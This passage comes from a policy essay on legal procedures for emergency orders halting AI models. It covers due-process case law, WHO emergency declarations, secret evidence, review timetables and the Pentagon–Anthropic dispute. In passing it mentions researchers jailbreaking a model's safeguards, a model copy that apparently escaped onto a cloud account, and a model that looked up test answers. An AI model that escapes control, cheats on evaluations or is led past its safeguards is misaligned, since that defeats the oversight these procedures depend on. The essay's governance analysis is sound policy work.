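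In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested explanations more directly by having someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier, giving a real reason, no reason or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). For a small job, 60 percent agreed without a reason, and over 90 percent agreed with either kind of reason. For a larger job, 24 percent agreed with no reason or an empty one, and 42 percent agreed with a real one. The study had only 120 participants, but it suggests that people examine reasons more closely when a request is a bigger burden, as a halt would be for a developer.

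In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 samples, John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt found that explanations helped more when the news was bad, and that excuses ("we had no choice") worked better than justifications ("we chose this for a good cause"). The part of the statement on milder measures comes closest to an excuse, which is another reason to write it carefully.

A fair procedure can matter to people nearly as much as a fair result. In 2001, Colquitt and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 183 studies of fairness, mostly in workplaces. People's satisfaction with an outcome had a correlation of about 0.6 with how fair they thought the outcome was, and about 0.5 with how fair they thought the procedure was. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) The two kinds of fairness were about equally important for trust.

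The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues are more sceptical. In their experiments, reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they preferred mattered far more. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had not shown that treating people more fairly makes them more likely to obey the law.

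The critics are probably right about the developer under the order. A company losing millions of dollars a day will judge the order mainly by those losses, however well it is explained. Explanations are more likely to persuade legislators, other developers and the public, who have less at stake and must decide whether to support the regulator's power. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies examined an order to halt an AI model.

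### How the World Health Organization explains an emergency

WHO has had to explain urgent decisions to the whole world. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an outbreak is extraordinary, could spread to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general makes this decision after getting advice from a committee of experts. Governments can ignore the recommendations that follow, so we can learn more from WHO about explaining an emergency than about enforcing an order.

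The committee first met about the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020. Half its members wanted a declaration, its chair said in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). China had 557 confirmed cases, the virus was spreading between people, and travellers had carried it abroad. But WHO (2020) announced only that members had "divergent views", and that several thought it too early for an alarm of such a "restrictive and binary nature". That objection was to the alarm itself, and WHO did not say which of the three criteria the outbreak had failed to meet.

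WHO declared the emergency on January 30, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases. *COVID-19* (2023), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concludes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22.

The committee had faced a similar complaint before. The legal scholar David Fidler wrote that when the committee considered an Ebola outbreak in 2019, it "inserted language that the IHR [International Health Regulations] does not contain" (Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*). Experts may also have learned to fear false alarms. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) suggests that criticism of WHO for overreacting to swine flu in 2009 may have contributed to its delay over Ebola in West Africa.

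The eight lost days in January probably mattered less than the delay that followed. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" because many governments took concerted action only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on March 11. That word had no legal meaning in the regulations, whereas the January declaration was the highest alert WHO could legally issue. Chatham House notes that very few people knew what the declaration meant. The Panel adds that waiting seemed less burdensome to governments than acting while the danger was uncertain. An AI regulator should therefore tell hospitals, cloud companies and other developers what to do, rather than assume they will understand an order from its name.

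In both January meetings, the committee asked WHO to consider a level of alert between alarm and no alarm. The amended regulations, which took effect in most member states on September 19, 2025 (South Centre, 2025), instead added a level above the existing alarm. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the text, which reserves this "pandemic emergency" for diseases that also threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. An official facing an early, uncertain outbreak still has no milder formal alarm to use. A graded response for AI needs most of its steps at the lower levels, where the evidence is thinnest.

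The amendments improved the explanations. The director-general must now send every member state the supporting evidence and the committee members' names and views, and then inform the public. The affected country may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so. An AI law could give developers the same right on the same condition.

WHO's declaration of an Ebola emergency on May 17, 2026 shows how well a quick explanation can work. The statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), begins with the legal basis and then addresses each of the three criteria. The director-general reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in one Congolese province, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. He admitted "significant uncertainties" about the true number of cases but said it was probably much higher because eight of the first 13 samples had tested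 positive. He also gave separate advice to affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else.

The first version mistakenly included a confirmed case in Kinshasa that turned out to be negative. WHO corrected it the same day and published the old and new wording side by side. The declaration remained valid because it did not depend on that case. The director-general also gave no reasons for finding that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, which is a more lasting weakness.

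The director-general acted before the expert committee met, which WHO (2026) called a first. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, and formal recommendations followed on May 22, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). This is close to the timetable proposed above for AI, which calls for brief reasons immediately and an outside check within days. WHO's check would be stronger if the director-general did not choose the committee's members.

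### When the reasons are secret

The main objection to publishing reasons is that doing so may help attackers or expose trade secrets. Usually only a small part of the statement is dangerous. In June, that part was the wording of the jailbreak. Lutnick could have revealed that outside researchers had got past the safeguards, what the model had then produced and who had checked the result. The developer should get the dangerous details too, because it has to make the repair, except for evidence that would identify a spy or a whistleblower.

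Trade secrets are often easier to handle, because the developer under the order owns most of them and can choose to release them. If the evidence comes from a competitor, a judge can let only the developer's outside lawyers see it, as American courts often do in patent disputes.

A classified annex lets the regulator give the judge and the legislative committee evidence that it cannot publish, but the regulator might put everything important there. President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. That right gives a company little protection if an agency classifies the whole file. An AI law should require the unclassified part to contain at least one factual claim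 that would justify the order if true and that the developer could try to disprove.

The government can sometimes win in court without secret evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and did not rely on the classified evidence the government had filed. But Congress had spent years building a public case against TikTok, and a regulator acting suddenly would have no such record.

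Cleared counsel are lawyers with permission to see secret evidence. Britain calls them special advocates and uses them in some deportation and terrorism cases. Once they have read the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. In 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must know enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

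The restriction would be a serious problem in a dispute about an AI test, because a lawyer alone could hardly tell whether the result was sound. Each large developer should therefore have a few engineers cleared as well as its lawyers. Clearances can take months, so this has to happen before an emergency. A judge, not the regulator, should decide which of them may see the file, because the regulator could otherwise exclude the most effective critics.

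Delayed release works best when someone can fix the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A regulator could treat a jailbreak the same way and release the technique once the developer has blocked it. No fix will make instructions for building a pathogen safe to publish, so the regulator should withhold them permanently but release the rest of its reasoning.

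Any delay needs a date on which release becomes automatic unless a judge extends the delay. Otherwise officials can keep putting off release, and the US testing framework is still unpublished.

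## Reviewing, renewing and ending the order

The reasons for an order help a developer only if it can bring them before someone with the power to end the order. The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, so the government must normally offer a hearing first. In an emergency it may act before holding a hearing, but courts then consider how soon it offered one.

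### When the government may act first

American courts start from the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, officials read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, decided he had recovered and stopped the payments. He argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. It ruled against him, partly because such decisions depend mostly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing, and partly because he would receive back payments if he later won.

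An AI order would add weight to both sides of that test. A halted developer may lose customers whom back payment would not bring back, and the evidence will be thinner than a doctor's report. But the government's interest in preventing a cyberattack or an epidemic is far greater than its interest in saving money on hearings.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered emergency orders to close dangerous mines. In 1972, a dam holding back coal waste had collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and the flood killed 124 people. Congress later required the Interior Department to close a surface mine immediately if an inspection found an imminent danger to the public. A lower court thought the criteria were too subjective, because one company had successfully appealed three closure orders. The justices thought the successful appeals showed that the review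 process was working, but added that a pattern of arbitrary orders might lead to a different ruling. A court could therefore uphold an AI regulator's power to issue emergency orders despite a few mistakes, as long as they were corrected promptly.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how soon a suspended bank official must get a hearing and a decision. A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. By law, he could have a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. The justices unanimously held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. They relied heavily on the indictment, because it meant an independent body had already found probable cause.

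A certificate from an independent testing body could play the same part in an AI case. Nothing comparable was made public to support Lutnick's June letter. The justices' reasoning about reputation fits AI less well. They thought the suspension would add little to the harm the indictment had already done to the banker's reputation, but a developer may have a good reputation until the order arrives.

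The Court had been stricter in 1979, when it considered New York's 15-day suspension of a horse trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. It held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but that the procedure was unconstitutional because he was likely to serve the whole 15 days before the state had to prove anything. A short halt to AI development therefore needs a very fast review.

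### The clocks other agencies use

| Order | Who reviews it, and how soon | In force meanwhile? | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC suspension of trading in one stock | A court of appeals, usually after the order has expired | Yes | 10 days for one set of facts |
| SEC emergency order for the whole market | The SEC when it extends the order, or a court of appeals | Yes | 30 days in total |
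| FAA emergency action against a pilot's or airline's certificate | A judge outside the FAA, who rules on the urgency within 5 days and holds a hearing within 30 | Yes, unless the judge finds no emergency | No fixed limit |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission order with immediate effect | A judge within the commission, with no fixed deadline | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Closure of a surface mine | The Interior Department, which answers requests for temporary relief within 5 days | Yes | 30 days without a public hearing |
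| Suspension of an indicted bank officer | The FDIC, within 90 days of a request | Yes | Until the criminal case ends |

The law limited SEC trading suspensions to ten days, but the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for a year, from April 1975 to May 1976, by issuing 37 orders in a row. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, sued. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could suspend trading for no more than ten days over any single set of circumstances, however often it reconsidered them. No suspension was in force by then, but the Court ruled anyway because such orders expire before a court can review them and Sloan was likely to face another.

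An AI law should adopt both holdings by forbidding a second emergency order based on the same facts and letting a court rule on an order after it has ended. Without the second rule, a government could avoid an unfavorable judgment by lifting the order first. Commerce withdrew its June controls a week after a customer sued, although the timing may have been a coincidence.

The law tightly limits how long the SEC's market-wide emergency orders can last. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, SEC (2001) used the full ten business days then allowed. By the 2008 financial crisis, it could extend an order to 30 calendar days in total if it found that the emergency still existed. SEC (2008) made that finding for two orders on the same day, one making it easier for companies to buy back their shares and one restricting a kind of short selling. In both extensions, the SEC said it had "carefully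 reevaluated the current state of the markets" and gave nearly identical reasons. An agency that renews its own order can easily reduce a required finding to boilerplate. Court review would hardly have helped, because GovInfo's *Court review of orders and rules* gives anyone harmed by a final order 60 days to petition, twice as long as an emergency order can last.

Aviation has a better procedure. According to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, groups of pilots and airlines backed a reform in 2000 because people who lost a certificate in an emergency had no due process. The appeal now goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains that a pilot must surrender the certificate immediately but has two days to dispute that there is an emergency. A judge rules on this from written papers within five days. The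 judge decides separately, after a hearing, whether the FAA was right to take the certificate. If the judge finds there was no emergency, the pilot can fly while that appeal continues.

Nuclear law favours the regulator most. A reactor's owner can ask a judge to set aside an order's immediate effect for lack of adequate evidence, but the judge may not suspend the order while considering the request. In March 1987, the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. It stayed shut for about two years. Giving the regulator this much latitude is defensible for a reactor, where one mistake could spread radiation over a large area, but an AI regulator would be tempted to claim the same latitude whenever a model is jailbroken.

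### A timetable from hour 0 to day 90

The timetable below continues the Friday-night case and combines the aviation judge's two questions with the SEC's firm limit. The periods are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The duty official signs a 72-hour hold and sends the one-page reasons | Reasonable grounds to believe that the trigger has been met |
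| Hour 48 | The judge and the legislative committee receive the file | Nothing further yet |
| Hour 72 | The hold lapses unless the board extends it to day 14 and a judge agrees, on paper, that the matter is urgent | A second test that confirms the first, or a good reason why it needs more time |
| Day 14 | The judge hears witnesses from both sides and ends the order or lets it run to day 30 | That the trigger has more likely than not been met |
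| Day 30 | The order expires unless a minister asks for renewal to day 60 and the judge agrees | Clear and convincing evidence of the trigger, and a reason why milder measures would fail |
| Day 60 | The judge may renew the order once more | The same, using new tests, and progress towards a permanent solution |
| Day 90 | The emergency order ends | Nothing, because any further restriction needs a different legal basis |

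The developer can also ask the regulator to reconsider at any time. An official who did not sign the order should answer within two days, and if nobody does, the request should go straight to the judge. The SEC's temporary orders against brokerage firms have no such automatic referral. A firm can ask the SEC to lift an order at any time, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 77h1*. But if the SEC issued the order without a hearing, the firm must wait for the SEC's decision before going to court, under the similar provision that CustomsMobile reproduces.

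If the hold lapsed on Monday night, the cloud company would not have to restart the escaped copy. It could still close the account under its own contract, and only the developer would have a claim to the files.

Ackerman's scheme requires a larger majority for each renewal, whereas here the standard of proof rises. The regulator should have to prove that the trigger was met, for instance that the model scored above the threshold in two properly run tests, rather than that the model is dangerous. The legislature decided that such a result justifies a halt when it chose the threshold. In the earlier illustration, a halt was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 1 percent, and a model that failed two tests with overlapping errors had a 29 percent chance of being dangerous. A judge who required danger to be more likely than not would have lifted the halt.

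A long halt still needs a stronger justification than a short one because it does more harm. The halt in that illustration prevents 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. If the halt lasts long enough to cause 10 units of harm instead of 1, the chance of danger has to exceed 10 percent. At 30 units it has to exceed 30 percent, so the 29 percent model no longer qualifies. The regulator therefore cannot justify a longer halt by presenting the Friday-night test again with more confidence. By day 60 it needs results from a slower and more realistic test.

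### What the judge should take on trust

A judge with three days cannot settle a dispute about an AI evaluation. The aviation judge has the same problem, so the regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The pilot may still submit evidence that the situation is not urgent. NBAA (2012), a business aviation trade group, and others objected that the assumption makes the allegations hard to dispute, but the NTSB kept the rule because of the short deadline.

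The rule would be reasonable at hour 72. In June, it would have required a judge to accept that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could still have submitted its tests of eight other models, because those tests were relevant to whether shutting down one model would have stopped anybody.

The assumption should end by day 14. Congress took a similar step for pilots in 2012. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* describes the law, which lets pilots take an emergency order to a federal court for "substantive independent and expedited review", although the order stays in force during the review.

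American courts traditionally defer to agencies most on scientific predictions, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when nuclear regulators estimated the risks of storing radioactive waste. An AI regulator with a few years' experience deserves less deference. The judge could order the parties to repeat a disputed test in front of a court-appointed expert, which would settle whether the model can write a working exploit. It is harder to test how much damage criminals would do with it, so the judge should give the regulator some latitude on that question, as long as it has treated comparable models the same way.

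### Who has to prove what

The banker in the Iowa case had to show that he posed no threat. A developer would find that burden almost impossible to meet, because tests cannot reliably prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The regulator should therefore have to prove that the trigger is met at every stage.

The developer should have to show that its repair works, because it knows the most about the repair. But it will need the regulator's testers to confirm the result, and slow testing could prolong a halt just as a formal renewal would. The law should give the testers a deadline, perhaps seven days. If they miss it, the developer should be able to take its own evidence to the judge.

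### When winning comes too late

A developer whose model is three months ahead of its rivals loses a third of that lead in a 30-day halt, and a court ruling cannot restore it. Much of the loss has already happened by the hearing on day 14. The developer also has reason not to rush the hearing, because a hasty one may go against it, as the justices noted about the banker.

Some of the damage is avoidable. An order against one dangerous use should let the developer keep selling the model for other uses and continue its research. If rival models have the same weakness, the order should cover them too, so that no developer gains a lead from the order.

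Compensation is harder to obtain. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Hodel* the Supreme Court left mine owners free to make that claim later. But courts rarely treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In 2002, the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment. A developer halted for 90 days would probably get nothing unless the AI law provided for compensation.

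If the government paid developers nothing for a mistaken halt, the regulator would have too little reason to avoid false alarms. If it paid all lost profits, one mistake might cost billions, and officials would hesitate to act in an emergency. A compromise is to repay provable expenses, such as customer refunds and the cost of idle computers, but not lost profits. Developers that skipped a required test or hid evidence should get nothing, while those that officials halted in bad faith should recover all their losses, including profits. Cloud companies should be immune from lawsuits for obeying an order.

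A levy on frontier developers could pay for this without drawing on the regulator's budget. In the earlier illustration of 20,000 models, 995 safe ones went on hold, and 50 of those then moved to a full halt. If each hold cost the developer $2 million in expenses and each full halt $100 million, the total would be about $7 billion, or $350,000 for each model tested. These figures are invented, but they show how insurance can make a loss that would ruin one company affordable for the industry.

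### How the order ends

Since the capability will remain, the order has to say what else would end the halt. Any one of three conditions should be enough.

**The safeguards work.** The order should specify in advance how the safeguards will be tested. If a classifier stops a technique 99 percent of the time, about the rate Anthropic reported for its new one, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The developer would therefore also have to show that it blocks accounts that keep trying. To be 95 percent confident that the technique succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success. They should also try new techniques, because attackers will.

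**The alarm was false.** The developer may prove that it authorised the copy, or testers may find that the model had looked up the answers. The regulator should then say publicly that it was wrong, since customers may otherwise assume that the developer negotiated an end to the order.

**Ordinary regulation has taken over.** The 737 MAX grounding shows how to make this handover without leaving a gap. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the emergency ban immediately for newly certified aircraft. For the existing American fleet, an ordinary safety directive replaced the ban upon publication and required repairs before each aircraft flew again. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training. The SEC similarly planned to turn its emergency reporting rule for short sellers into an interim regulation and ask for public comment (SEC, 2008). It set its ban on short selling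 of financial shares to expire three business days after Congress passed the bank rescue.

An AI regulator would have to begin the ordinary proceeding well before day 90. If the regulator has no permanent power over such models, the legislature should have to vote on the case before the order ends. It would be reckless to put a model that can design pathogens back on sale because the regulator and the legislature had both missed a deadline.

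Concessions unrelated to the danger should not count toward ending the order. Anthropic's promise of early access to its future models may be good policy, but it did nothing to stop the June jailbreak. A regulator that can lift a halt in exchange for unrelated promises has a reason to prolong it.

### Reviewing every use and near use

The fuller account due 90 days after an order ends should come from people outside the agency that issued it. The NTSB is again a model, because it investigates air accidents but doesn't write the safety rules. The reviewers should publish a timeline and report what the halt cost, whether the danger was real and whether the threshold should change. They should judge the officials on what was known at the time, or the next official will wait for proof of danger before issuing an order.

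A near use needs the same treatment. This could be a case where a trigger fired but the regulator decided not to act, the regulator withdrew a hold within hours, or nobody answered a warning. The 90 days should then run from the decision or the missed warning. Companies will be more willing to supply the facts if the law bars regulators from using company reports to punish honest mistakes.

Even if every order were reviewed, the reviews would mostly reveal false alarms, because no order is issued when a test misses a dangerous model. The reviewers should therefore also retest a random sample of the models that passed, using methods developed since. If some of these models turn out to be dangerous, the regulator can correct the test and, where necessary, issue a new order based on that evidence.

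## Why emergency measures get struck down or repealed

Even when an emergency order has a sound trigger, written reasons and a prompt hearing, courts can strike it down, legislatures can repeal it, the executive can withdraw it, or widespread non-compliance can undo it. These reversals have different causes, so a drafter who guards against one may still be exposed to the others.

### When officials stretch a law

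Since 2021, the US Supreme Court has stopped three large emergency measures, each by a 6–3 vote. In each case, officials had used an old law for something it did not clearly allow.

In September 2020, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned most evictions of tenants who could not pay their rent, reasoning that evicted tenants would crowd together and spread COVID-19. Congress had passed its own ban in March, but it expired after 120 days, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass'n of Realtors* (2021). The CDC relied instead on a 1944 law that lets it make rules to stop disease from crossing state lines and gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples.

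When the landlords' challenge first reached the Supreme Court, Kavanaugh (2021), in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, agreed with them that the CDC had exceeded its powers. He still cast the deciding vote in June to leave the eviction ban in place, because it was due to end on July 31. On August 3, the CDC issued a narrower version for areas with high transmission, which was to last until October (Network for Public Health Law's *Alabama Association of Realtors*). After this renewal, the Court ended the ban on August 26. The majority said that the CDC's reading of the law would leave "no limit" to its powers, and that any further ban was up to Congress (Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*). Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the Court should not decide such a question without full briefing and argument, as the legal journalist Amy Howe reported.

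The workplace vaccination rule did not last as long. In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with at least 100 staff to require vaccination or weekly tests, a rule that covered about 84 million workers. OSHA relied on a 1970 law that lets it issue emergency standards without the usual public comment when workers face a "grave danger". The Court blocked the rule on January 13, 2022, because it read the law as covering the dangers of work, and people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. It added that OSHA could still regulate jobs with a special risk, such as laboratory research on the virus.

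On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let another vaccination rule take effect. That rule covered staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal health money, under a law that lets the health secretary set conditions to protect their patients. Both rules required vaccination against the same disease, but the second more closely matched the powers granted by its statute.

President Trump's emergency tariffs lasted about a year. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to tax imports. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25 percent on goods from Canada and Mexico, up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10 percent for every trading partner. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court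 Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that this does not include the power to tax imports, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

In each of these cases, the Court objected to the remedy without finding that the danger was imaginary. The Court's three liberals dissented in both pandemic cases but joined three conservatives to strike down the tariffs, so party loyalty does not fully explain the votes.

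The ruling against the eviction ban made the next measure harder to defend, because the Court cited it five months later when it blocked the vaccination rule. The ban had lasted almost a year, and an official might argue that an unlawful order is still useful if it lasts long enough. But an AI regulator that relies on a law written for another purpose, as Commerce did in June 2026, might get the month it needs and leave its successor with a precedent against acting at all.

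### When legislatures remove the power

A court usually strikes down a single measure, but a legislature can remove the power to take similar measures at all. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with laws that permanently weakened public-health powers. It found that legislators in at least 16 states had limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. By March 2023, The Washington Post had counted at least 30 states that had passed laws weakening public-health powers.

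Some of these laws improved the emergency power. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters amended their constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky set a similar limit of 30 days for many of its governor's emergency orders. Both changes resemble Ackerman's proposal that an emergency should continue only if legislators vote to extend it.

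Other laws prohibited a particular response, however serious the danger. Ohio stopped local health boards from quarantining people unless a doctor had diagnosed them or they had been in direct contact with someone diagnosed. That limit may suit a disease that is easy to trace, but officials could need broader orders for one that spreads before people feel ill.

The causes of these laws are harder to establish than their number. Republicans controlled nearly all the legislatures in the Post's count, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, circulated a model bill limiting emergency powers. But Ohio's Republican legislators overrode a veto by their own party's governor, and New York's Democrats curbed the powers of Governor Andrew Cuomo, a fellow Democrat, after his administration had understated deaths among nursing-home residents. Legislators of both parties seem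 to have resented governors who ruled by order for a year. Public trust had also fallen. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought public-health officials were doing a good or excellent job dropped from 79 percent in March 2020 to about half by early 2022.

This evidence cannot separate the effect of party from the effects of time and lost trust, because all three pushed in the same direction in many states. It does suggest that a legislature with no regular vote on an emergency may eventually use its power to change the law.

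### When governments retreat or people refuse

Withdrawals are hard to classify because governments rarely admit that they backed down. China's regulator came close to admitting it when it suspended its stock-market circuit breaker after four trading days and said the rule had done more harm than good. It is unclear whether Commerce backed down when it withdrew its June order, because Anthropic had by then fixed the reported flaw.

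In a similar case, Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings with trucks. Banks froze some of the protesters' accounts. Nine days later, while the Senate was still debating the emergency, the government revoked it and said the danger had passed. Ending the measure early limited the harm but did not settle whether it was lawful, and in January 2024 a federal judge ruled that invoking the Act had been unreasonable.

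Non-compliance can also end an emergency measure, but more slowly. During the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, Congress threatened to withhold highway money from any state that allowed driving above 55 miles an hour. The limit was supposed to be temporary, but Congress made it permanent a year later. By the mid-1980s, most drivers on rural interstate highways were exceeding it, and Montana was fining many speeders $5. Congress relaxed the limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. The National Research Council estimated in 1984 that slower and more uniform driving was preventing 2,000 to 4,000 deaths a year, but drivers had accepted the limit as a way to save fuel, and the fuel shortage had ended.

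The few companies that an AI order binds directly would struggle to ignore it openly, but users who already have a model's weights could do so easily. Another government might also decline to help. On March 30, 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, California's governor ordered officials to review federal decisions that give companies this label. If they find a label improper, state agencies are to get guidance on how to keep buying from the company, according to *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (Fredly, 2026).

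### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged products out of military systems. He also barred every military contractor from doing business with the company.

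This is the closest thing yet to a fully litigated emergency order against a frontier developer, though it was not a halt, because the public could still use Claude. Hegseth used two statutes, so two courts have ruled on nearly the same facts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the first designation and the wider bans on March 26, and she ruled against the government on most claims in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a weak government case. All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic could have corrected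 the memo's mistake if anyone had asked.

The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent six identical letters asserting that they would not, without discussing any specific measure. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found no urgency that could excuse the lack of notice, since the department decides when to install a new model.

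The other designation has survived so far. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

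The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The one Lin applied covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she did not think a supplier became an adversary by insisting on its contract terms. The appeals court in Washington read the second statute more broadly. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The appeals court also gave the military's predictions far more deference than Lin did.

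On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. In the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

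For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. But by the end of the California case, government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the broadest measure, a ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### Pressure from rivals

Even an order that every court upholds will face growing demands to lift it, because the halted developer's rivals keep working. The developer's investors and employees will complain first, and politicians may then worry that the country is falling behind. Fredly reports that Trump made this argument against state AI laws in November 2025, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

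The argument is weak against a 72-hour hold, since no rival can gain much in three days. It gets stronger as the halt continues, because the developer loses more money and a rival has more time to release an equally capable model. Attackers could then use the rival's model, so the halt would protect the public less. In the earlier illustration, a halt that cost 10 units and could prevent 100 units of harm was justified if the chance of danger exceeded 10 percent. If a rival's release cuts the preventable harm to 20 units, the chance has to exceed 50 percent.

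People who favour coordinated restraint accept much of this argument but draw a different conclusion. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind, so he wants rival states to stop together and verify that the others have stopped. A catastrophically dangerous model would threaten every country, wherever it was built, so each government would have its own reason to take part. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

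Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today. Verification would also be harder in one respect than it is for missiles, where a country can show inspectors an empty silo. No country can yet prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the best openly published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

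Without a treaty, a national regulator can halt every domestic model that meets the trigger, but not foreign ones. A long national halt therefore needs a diplomatic effort alongside it, or the case for ending the halt will strengthen every month.

Waiting also carries risks. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. He cites estimates that such progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take between about 170 and 3,300 a year from now. A rule that covered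 only large clusters of chips could become useless even if no one repealed it.

Politics could also prevent a halt. As businesses, armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, a halt will hurt more of them, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against it. Most of these claims are forecasts. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and he concludes that governments should act early.

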